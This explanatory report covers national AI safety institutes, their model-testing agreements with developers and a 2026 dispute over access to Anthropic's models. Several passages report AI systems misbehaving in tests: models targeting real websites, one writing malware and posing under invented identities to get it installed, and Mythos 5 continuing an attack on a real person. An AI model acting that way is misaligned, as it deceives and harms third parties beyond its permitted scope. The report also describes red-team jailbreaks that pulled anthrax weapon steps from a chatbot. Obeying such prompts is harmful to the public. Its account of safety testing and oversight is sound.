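# International backing for national AI safety institutes: what governments and AI developers commit to when they endorse them

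## What a national AI safety institute does and what powers it lacks

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It works mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and mainly uses evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Britain and the United States set up the first two institutes in November 2023. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had set up their own by May 2026, according to a New York Times article republished in The Indian Express. Several of these governments have worked together since 2024 in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

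The institutes need backing because private companies own the models. To test a frontier model before its release, a government tester needs the developer's permission, called pre-deployment access. The leading developers are mostly American, so institutes elsewhere usually have to ask a foreign firm. Open-weight models are an exception because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone can download and test. The British AI Security Institute did so with two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their hacking skills matched those of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Permission therefore matters most for the newest closed models before their public release.

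Institutes seek support from companies, which can supply models, and from other governments, which can lend expertise and act on the results. An endorsement is any public act of support, such as giving a speech or signing a document.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins when the developer gives the testers access to a model, often in a version that differs from the one the public will use. Eastern Eye reported in August 2026 that researchers at the British institute remove many of the restrictions found in public versions to learn what the system might do if someone misused it. They are not told how the company trained the model, so they have to judge it largely from its behaviour.

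Some tests probe a model's safeguards through red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. In one test described in the New York Times article, four of the institute's experts tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax as a weapon. The chatbot refused when they asked for the ingredients in various ways. They then ran their own algorithm, which sent thousands of automated questions and prompts until the chatbot produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. One useful measure is how long the safeguards last. The institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. In December 2025, the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general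 way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours across model generations. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

Other tests measure a skill. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model looks for weaknesses in a simulated computer network, and testers record how far it gets. One exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. In chemistry and biology, testers want to measure "uplift", the help that a model adds to what a person already knows. The American institute worked on a test of this kind with the company Scale AI, which released it in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the test's 600 chemistry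 questions, whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly; the best answered about two-thirds correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

The tests can themselves create risks. In July 2026 the British institute gave models unrestricted internet access during a hacking exercise, and 10 of the 122 AI systems tested targeted real websites instead of simulated ones. One wrote malicious software and contacted software owners under invented identities to persuade them to install it. Eastern Eye reported no real-world harm. The institute halted some of its testing, tightened its controls and reported itself to the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

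The institute then sends its findings to the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the New York Times. The developer decides what to fix, because the institute has no power to order a repair or delay a release.

The last step is publication, which covers only part of the work. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public for fear of its hacking skills, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published findings six days later. It keeps much of its other research private and shares it with selected agencies and companies. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test and not the skill. This is a technical reason to keep the test questions secret, but not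 the results.

### Origins at Bletchley and changes of name

The British institute originated in a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development had surprised even them. The new institute took over safety research and evaluations from his government's Frontier AI Taskforce, while the science ministry kept the work on public-sector uses of AI, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The government announced the plan about a week before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute* dates the founding to 2 November 2023, the summit's second day. The launch release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave the institute's first task as building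 the processes for testing new models before they launch.

At the same summit, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced an American institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement and standards agency. She promised a "formal partnership" with the British institute.

All 28 governments present, including China's, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reports that the signatories agreed to identify shared AI risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop risk-based policies in their own countries. These policies are to include evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. The declaration adds that national approaches may differ with circumstances and legal frameworks. A government could therefore sign it without promising to found an institute, test any particular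 model or accept another country's results. More than 100 civil society organisations had called the summit "a missed opportunity", saying that big technology companies dominated it and that the people most likely to feel the effects of AI, such as workers, were not represented.

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February, days after an AI summit in Paris, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*. Explaining the change in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he wrote that the institute's work concerned serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and did not centre on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He presented these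 as the team's priorities from the start. The 2023 launch release only partly supports that, because one of the tools it promised would analyse training data for bias.

The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave a more combative account of the change. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes him as saying that censorship and regulation had been disguised as national security and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre kept much of the institute's testing work. It was still to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security.

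The United States renamed its centre a second time in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### Staff, money and legal powers

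| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Host ministry | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce, through NIST |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A "tiny" division without a permanent head, in the words of ABC News |
| Budget | About £66 million a year | About $10 million a year |
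| Legal powers | None to approve, ban or demand a model | Tests models under voluntary agreements |

The British entries come from the AI Security Institute's description of itself. A GOV.UK page lists the Cabinet Office as its host ministry, but the institute's own site still listed the science department at the end of November 2026.

Reports of total British funding also differ, because they count different things. A Mint opinion column of September 2026 says the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025. At £66 million a year, that would last more than three and a half years, so it is probably a settlement for several years. In May 2026 The New York Times put the institute's government funding at £360 million without naming a period, which looks like a running total since the start. The October 2026 budget then added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards,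 according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That addition equals the gap between the two earlier totals but cannot explain it, because the higher figure was published five months before the budget. The annual budget is the safest figure for comparing countries.

On that measure the American centre has about one-eighth of the British sum, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. Its position is also less settled. The government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could soften findings in the industry's favour; others expect it to bring the centre more prominence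 and perhaps more money. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. On 24 November it released for public comment a draft guideline on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but this covers method and does not report how any particular model performed.

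The British institute does not approve or ban models and cannot compel a developer to hand one over, and more money would not change its legal position. It was designed this way from the start. An early description published by the UK Parliament states that the institute "is not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation". The position was the same three years later. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), on 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, both of which a company may decline.

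The institute does have influence through its advice. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), set out their concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and Burnham quoted them to a parliamentary committee the same day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported their warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, though they called themselves "highly uncertain". Burnham has since made an agreement on AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

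### Declaration, memorandum, pledge and statute

Governments and companies express support for this work in four kinds of text, which differ in who makes the promise and what happens when someone breaks it.

A declaration is a joint public statement in which several governments record what they agree on and what they intend to do. A government that does nothing afterwards risks embarrassment at most. The Bletchley Declaration is the model for those that came after.

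A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement between two parties on how they will work together. The British institute has one with Google DeepMind on joint research. A memorandum can be far more specific than a declaration, naming the projects, the people and the information each side will share. It is usually not legally binding, and either party can let the cooperation lapse.

In a company pledge, the developer itself makes the promise. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, the heads of several leading developers undertook to monitor their frontier models, commission outside assessments and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Trump also signed the accord, but his signature does not make it law. It is voluntary and "morally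 binding", and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting between King Charles and AI leaders and were published on 4 December 2026, are a weaker commitment. They offer values for judging choices about AI but do not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system", according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

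A statute creates binding duties that an authority can enforce. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example, would require operators of essential services such as energy and water to report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours, and would toughen the fines for breaking the rules. No British statute gives the AI Security Institute comparable power over frontier developers, although European Union law does place duties on the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models.

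## How institutes get models to test from developers

An institute that cannot demand a model has to agree terms with the company that owns it. The terms determine which models the institute can test, how early and in what form it gets them, who learns the results and how much the public is told. Two documents show what governments have obtained. One is a British memorandum with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in full. The other is an American announcement that summarises agreements with several developers.

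### The agreements so far

The US institute announced its first research and testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Trump administration later renegotiated both to fit its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had done more than 40 evaluations by then. As Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, the law does not set out the centre's task of managing voluntary agreements, so a later commerce secretary could rewrite them again or let them lapse.

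In addition to these agreements, the White House completed a voluntary framework in early August 2026 for testing the hacking skills of advanced American models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. More than a month later, it had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

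At the Bletchley summit, developers agreed to pre-release testing, but in May 2024 the House of Commons science committee found that the new British institute could not get access to some companies' models. Research Professional News quoted the committee as calling this a "major concern". The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, according to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*. Access later improved, and by October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, a minister said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

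The agreement with Google DeepMind followed on 11 December 2025. The science department (DSIT) signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) for the government, and it runs for 36 months. Most of it is unrelated to testing and covers AI in public services, a version of Google's Gemini model that follows England's national curriculum, and early use of the company's research tools by British scientists. The institute appears in the last of the memorandum's three sections. The institute and the company also launched a separate research memorandum that day, and AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes it.

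### The terms one by one

Google DeepMind commits to giving the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum does not list or define these models, so in practice the company decides which systems count and whether they include models used only by its own staff. The American agreements may be broader. NIST mentioned evaluations of leading models that were still unreleased in May 2026, which suggests that testing can begin before launch.

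Neither the memorandum nor NIST's summary specifies how many days before release testers get a model. The timing matters because a developer may have time to retrain the model if testers find a fault a month before launch, but can only delay the launch, add a filter or accept the risk if they find it on the last day. The word "priority" also doesn't specify which government goes first when two want the same model, a question that became the central problem in September 2026.

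The form of access determines what a test can measure. Through the public interface, testers send prompts and read answers as any customer would. They can judge the product's safeguards this way but not the model's underlying skills, so they also ask for less restricted versions. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply the American centre with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, but the results then describe a different system from the one on sale. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, after the model attacked a real software project during a British test in July 2026, the company said it had been running without the safeguards of its general-release models.

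Some testers can also read a model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text it produces while working through a problem before answering. A trace can help testers tell a mistake from a deliberate act. In the Mythos 5 case, the British institute found from the trace that the model often treated real targets as simulated ones. Monitoring such traces is one of the first topics of the British research memorandum, under which Google DeepMind (2025) says it will share proprietary models, data and ideas.

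The deepest form of access would be a copy of the model's weights, its trained parameters. Testers could then run the model on their own machines, alter it, and repeat a test months later without asking the developer. Neither the DSIT memorandum nor NIST's summary mentions weights. Developers have an obvious reason to refuse to share them, since anyone with a copy would have the product.

The developer normally sees the findings, as do parts of the government. In the United States, evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security experts, gives regular feedback. The American agreements also support testing in classified settings, so some results will stay with people who have security clearances. The British memorandum protects personal data but has no clause specifying who may see test results or allowing Britain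 to share them with another country's institute.

It has no clause on publishing test results either, although the research memorandum provides for joint publications. In practice, disclosure is at ministers' discretion. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that the institute publishes results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is the opposite of what the MPs had asked for in 2024, and it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a developer refused access or granted it without announcing it.

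The developer also decides whether to release a model. On the same day, Narayan answered a question about what the government could do if the institute judged that a model might seriously help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In his answer, also on Parallel Parliament, he pointed to the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and to laws on chemical and biological incidents. He named no power to delay or prohibit a release.

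Critics see this as the arrangement's main weakness. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the institute's pre-release work had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Her example supports the case for a power to act on findings, but it is weaker evidence of the tests' quality, because the government had declined to say whether xAI gave the institute access and the institute concentrates on threats such as weapons and cyber-attacks.

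The British memorandum creates no financial commitments. It is also voluntary and not legally binding, so Google DeepMind could stop supplying models at any time without breaking a contract.

### What each side gains

Developers get skilled testing for free. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Xander Davies, the head of the British red team, told the New York Times in an article carried by The Indian Express. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the British institute "highly effective" and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

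Developers would find some of this help hard to buy. The institute's staff include former intelligence officers, weapons inspectors and public health researchers. To judge whether a chatbot's answer about a nerve agent would work, a tester may need secret government information that a private company has no right to hold. A government body can run the test in a classified setting and tell the company only what it needs to fix. OpenAI has pressed American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI finds the work useful, though it may also prefer voluntary testing to a regulator.

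Access mainly gives an institute more time to prepare for new capabilities. A government that tested only open-weight models would learn of a new hacking skill months after it appeared in the leading closed models. With early access, it can warn the people who defend networks. Britain's institute and its National Cyber Security Centre have issued joint guidance on preparing for frontier AI, according to a minister's statement to the House of Lords recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

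Governments also want to know how fast the technology is moving and who is ahead. The DSIT memorandum covers sharing information on signs of accelerating progress and on economic effects. NIST lists a clear view of "the state of international AI competition" among the benefits of its agreements. A government that values access for this reason may not want even a close ally to see a model first.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

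The British institute's best-known success was testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access.

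The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Six days is a short time to test a model, check the results and write them up, so the institute probably started before the announcement. That would fit its usual practice of testing Anthropic's models before release.

Anthropic had made a claim that outsiders could not check and that also advertised the power of its product. The institute could test the claim and had nothing to sell. Britain obtained evidence about a model that it could not have bought or downloaded. The evidence was useful because banks, utilities and software firms were then deciding how worried to be. By May, the New York Times reported, the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that partly resembled the British approach.

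In this case, the institute had access only because Anthropic chose to include it, and Anthropic could choose differently for the next version.

### The withheld model of September 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to bar foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The British institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, so the ban did no lasting damage to its access to that model, but it alarmed other institutes. According to Yoo's *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (2026), the head of South Korea's institute said delegates at a meeting in Seoul had asked for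 earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar step.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without giving it to the British institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, said this was the first time the institute had not taken part in pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials feared that more American companies would turn protectionist. The institute confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it had not received the model, and said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it.

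Politico reported a possible explanation on 24 September, saying that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that the official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

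The request is well attested, but only by unnamed officials. Nobody has confirmed that it was why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the report. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, Anthropic's launch announcement said the company was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. This makes a government role likely but does not prove it.

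The official also called the review "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September, so either the American reviewers had already finished with Astra, or the policy was newer or looser than the official claimed.

Reports differ on how much access Britain lost. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts the September news as Anthropic's second refusal within a month, but Mint and Business Standard identify only Mythos 5.1 as a model the institute did not receive. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

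On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the US government, according to The Indian Express. This confirms that some testing was under way, but not that Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies in Politico's report, had resumed supplying models, because Narayan named only Google's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's story and a Telegraph report of 11 October that the White House had reversed course. By then the gap in access to Mythos 5.1 had lasted almost six weeks, and Narayan did not say whether it had ended.

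Better drafting could have solved only part of the problem.

| Possible term | Likely effect in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Priority access, as Google DeepMind promised | None. The promise is voluntary and does not rank British testers against the developer's own government. |
| A fixed number of days before release | A missed deadline would have exposed the problem sooner, but Britain could not have enforced it. |
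| A duty to tell the institute about any request to withhold a model | Earlier warning, without access. |
| A legally binding contract | Some protection against an informal request, but none against an export ban like the one in June, which the company had to obey. |
| A copy of the weights | Continued testing of models already in Britain, but no help with a new one. |
| An agreement between the two governments on who tests when | The most direct remedy, for as long as Washington kept to it. |

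A British law requiring access would have faced a similar limit. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone there. The dispute was over what an American company could share with a foreign government, which only the American government could decide. Narayan acknowledged this when he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement would last.

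### Whether dependence on goodwill softens the findings

An institute that needs a company's future models for testing has a reason not to anger that company. It could avoid doing so without falsifying anything, by choosing less demanding tests, reporting a bad result only in private, or delaying publication until public attention has faded.

The worry is reasonable. The British institute keeps much of its research private, and the government will not say which developers cooperate. The institute's first trends report, in December 2025, presented "aggregated results" from more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Readers can see from such figures where the technology is heading but cannot easily tell which company did worst. When New York Times reporters watched the red team extract a recipe for anthrax from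 a chatbot, the newspaper agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot, which may well have been right but also spared the developer bad publicity.

This secrecy has been difficult for Parliament to scrutinise. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, complained in a letter to the institute's director that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date it then offered fell when members were away (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

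The government's commercial ties add to the concern. Under the memorandum that promises access to Google DeepMind's models, the company will also explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments. One clause states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competitions for public contracts. This guards against open favouritism, but the government still has an interest in staying on good terms with a supplier. Personal ties also raise concerns. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, but Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while working for Anthropic. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called that "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA does not run the institute's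 tests, so the case raises questions about the government's closeness to Anthropic more than about any of the institute's findings.

The institute's defenders can reply that it has published findings unfavorable to developers. It has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. On 23 October 2026, less than two months after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the institute published a damaging account of Mythos 5's behavior in the July test. The model had continued its attack after receiving information that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. An institute willing to do anything to regain access would probably not have published that account so soon after losing it.

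The review was joint, and Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, so this is good evidence only that the institute will publish bad news when the developer agrees to it. What happens when a developer objects is unknown, because such a dispute would probably stay private.

Commercial interests also favour candour. A developer that wants to find faults before criminals do gains nothing from a flattering test. The institute also works with several developers, so losing one would hurt but not close it. These arguments are stronger for the private report to the company than for the public one, because a company may want to know about every fault but prefer that its customers don't.

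Even an institute independent of the companies might not report its findings candidly. Critics of the American centre, which no longer publishes reports on particular systems, worry about influence from the White House as well as from the industry. Private evaluation firms, including any that developers invite to work inside their offices, are even more exposed to pressure, because a developer can restrict their access or stop using them.

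This evidence suggests that institutes' dependence on developers is more likely to affect what the public sees than what testers write down. A published list of the models each developer had supplied, with dates and refusals, would help readers interpret an institute's silence about a model without revealing test questions. Giving the institute a right to publish its main findings after a fixed delay, long enough for the developer to fix problems, would go further. The British memorandum contains neither measure.

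## How an institute wins the support of other governments

The White House request of September 2026 showed that an institute's access to models can depend on a government as much as on a company. Other governments can also help in more ordinary ways, by lending testers, sharing intelligence about attacks, and acting on findings within their own borders. An institute can seek their support in five ways, listed from least to most effort: publishing results they need, helping them build institutes of their own, signing partnerships with individual countries, working through the international Network, and getting national leaders to back a shared text at a summit.

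### Why a government would back a foreign institute

Frontier models cross borders easily, as do the people and programs that misuse them. In September 2026, according to Business Standard, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Australia has its own institute, but the model came from an American company. A government in that position benefits if a better-connected tester finds the danger first and warns it.

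Most states also lack the means to do the work alone. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* estimates that the United States and China hold around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 those two countries released 73 cutting-edge models, compared with 13 from all other countries combined. Testing a model costs far less than building one, but it requires specialists in hacking, weapons and machine learning, who are scarce everywhere. Few small countries could match the British institute's budget, but by supporting it they can cheaply get some of what it learns.

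The American export ban of June 2026 made the problem more urgent. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the ban prompted the G7 countries to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies could use the restricted models for cyber defence. A state with a respected testing institute, or close ties to one, could reasonably hope to be among the first approved.

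### Publishing results and sharing skills

Publishing test results is the cheapest way for an institute to win support, because it has already paid for the testing. Britain's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 did the most to promote its institute. Later that month Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that "many other countries are extremely interested in working with us". She wanted Britain to work on AI security with other "middle powers", meaning countries that have some strength in AI but cannot rival the United States or China. *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (ARY News, 2026) reports that she named France, Germany and Canada, and said the aim was to help shape a technology that the two largest powers dominate. She also promised to publish best practice on evaluating models when the institutes met in July.

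The evaluation gave Britain something to offer these countries, but their interest doesn't commit them to anything, and it lasts only as long as the institute has new findings to share. The British testers had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September, so they had no results of their own to pass on, and other governments had to rely on the company and on American agencies. Some of the most useful findings are also too dangerous to publish, so a government that wants to know exactly how testers extracted a weapons recipe needs a private channel.

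Helping another state build an institute takes more work. On 30 November 2026 Burnham said he was opening up the British institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. He named no countries and set no terms in the announcement. He mentioned £500 million from the budget, but that money was for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting British schools, hospitals and councils. The offer would mainly require staff time, because testers who train foreign colleagues have less time to test models.

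In return, Britain could gain partners that use similar methods, can repeat its tests and can explain the results to their own ministers. Such partners are more useful than ones that merely approve of the work. But training does not give a new institute access to closed models, so without agreements with developers it would be limited mainly to open-weight models. It would also depend on its own government's continued interest, and the American centre's trouble in keeping a director shows how quickly even an established institute can become unstable.

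### Partnerships between two countries

Two governments can agree on more than a group of ten can, and they can share material that neither would publish. When Britain launched its institute in November 2023, it had already agreed bilateral partnerships with the American institute and the government of Singapore, according to *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

Its partnership with Canada is the best documented recent example. The two countries announced a Science of AI Safety Partnership in May 2024. A year later, around the G7 summit in Alberta, they reached a wider agreement that included a partnership between their institutes and a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, point out that the summit mostly ignored the governance of the leading models. The bilateral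 deal kept some cooperation going when the G7 had turned to growth and competitiveness.

On 13 October 2026, the UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership. Their announcement, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026), includes both firm and tentative plans.

| Subject | What the governments say they will do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Work together on AI security standards that are compatible across borders | Which common international standards to pursue; they will first identify priorities |
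| Information | Improve information sharing, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, and share lessons on resilience at home | What each side must share, and how quickly |
| Technical work | Set up regular exchanges on model capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods | Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which they will only explore |

The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The two countries can share sensitive reports through its secure channels instead of building a new system. However, the United States is the alliance's largest member, so a partnership that relies on these channels is unlikely to let them bypass the US government.

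Coordinated evaluations would probably be the most valuable item in the table. Two institutes could divide a long list of tests between them, or run the same test separately to catch mistakes. The governments agreed only to explore the idea, which is understandable because neither owns the models. A developer that has given Britain access to a model has not necessarily agreed to let Canada see it. Staff exchanges raise a similar problem, since a visiting tester may need security clearance and the developer's consent.

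The announcement has no budget, timetable or target number of exchanges. A year from now, an outsider could check whether the regular exchanges had begun, but would struggle to tell whether information sharing had improved.

The partnership did solve a diplomatic problem for Britain, by letting it work closely with Canada without joining a leaders' call for control of frontier models. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had signed the call in September, but Britain and the United States had not. Three weeks later, the British government listed Carney's signature among recent steps "to advance global AI security" and renewed its partnership with Canada.

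An agreement offers less protection when the partner is stronger. In his speech to the United Nations on 22 September, Burnham described the institute as working side by side with the United States and announced a new partnership with Washington to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Two days later, the White House request to withhold models from the institute became public. Washington reversed the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Friendly relations had not prevented the dispute, though they may have helped to end it.

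### The Network, from Seoul to San Francisco

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which governments released at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Six months later, representatives of institutes and similar government offices met in San Francisco to launch the Network as a permanent forum. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists ten founding members, from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, one of the three middle powers that Kendall later named, had no seat of its own. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration a year earlier, was not a founding member.

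The mission statement sets out four areas of work. The members plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced systems and share the most relevant results. They plan to build common best practices for testing, possibly by running joint exercises and exchanging results from domestic tests. They also plan to develop shared ways of interpreting tests, and to give countries at all levels of development access to information and technical tools.

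All four plans include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and members undertake them only in line with their existing mandates. A member can therefore withhold an embarrassing result without breaking a promise. Technical offices cannot bind their governments, and several of them hold results that belong partly to a developer, so firmer wording would probably have meant fewer members or a much longer negotiation.

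Membership requires little from an institute beyond travel, staff time and its share of any joint exercise. The institute can compare its methods with those of nine others and learn of problems it has not yet met. For a small institute, this may be the only regular contact with the testers who see the newest models. A leading institute may also get its own methods adopted elsewhere. The members' work together later led to joint guidance on testing.

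The Network's weakness is that its members run tests, while other parts of government decide who gets the models. Although the United States was a founding member, its partners had no right to a warning before the export ban of June 2026. They could only ask for one, as delegates did in Seoul afterwards.

The members later renamed the forum the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, most likely for political reasons. "Safety" had become an awkward word in Washington, and the American and British institutes also dropped it from their names. Shamir and Khullar connect the two institutes' name changes to a wider turn towards innovation, national sovereignty and competition. The Network's new name describes methods that all the members use, and a government that dislikes talk of safety can still support better measurement. The political explanation is inferred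 from the order of events, and the members may also have wanted a more exact description of their work.

### Burnham's campaign for a Manchester Compact

Asking national leaders for support takes the most effort. The host has to spend months negotiating, and each concession on wording may weaken the result. But if the leaders agree, their support can politically commit whole governments, including the ministries that control exports, budgets and laws.

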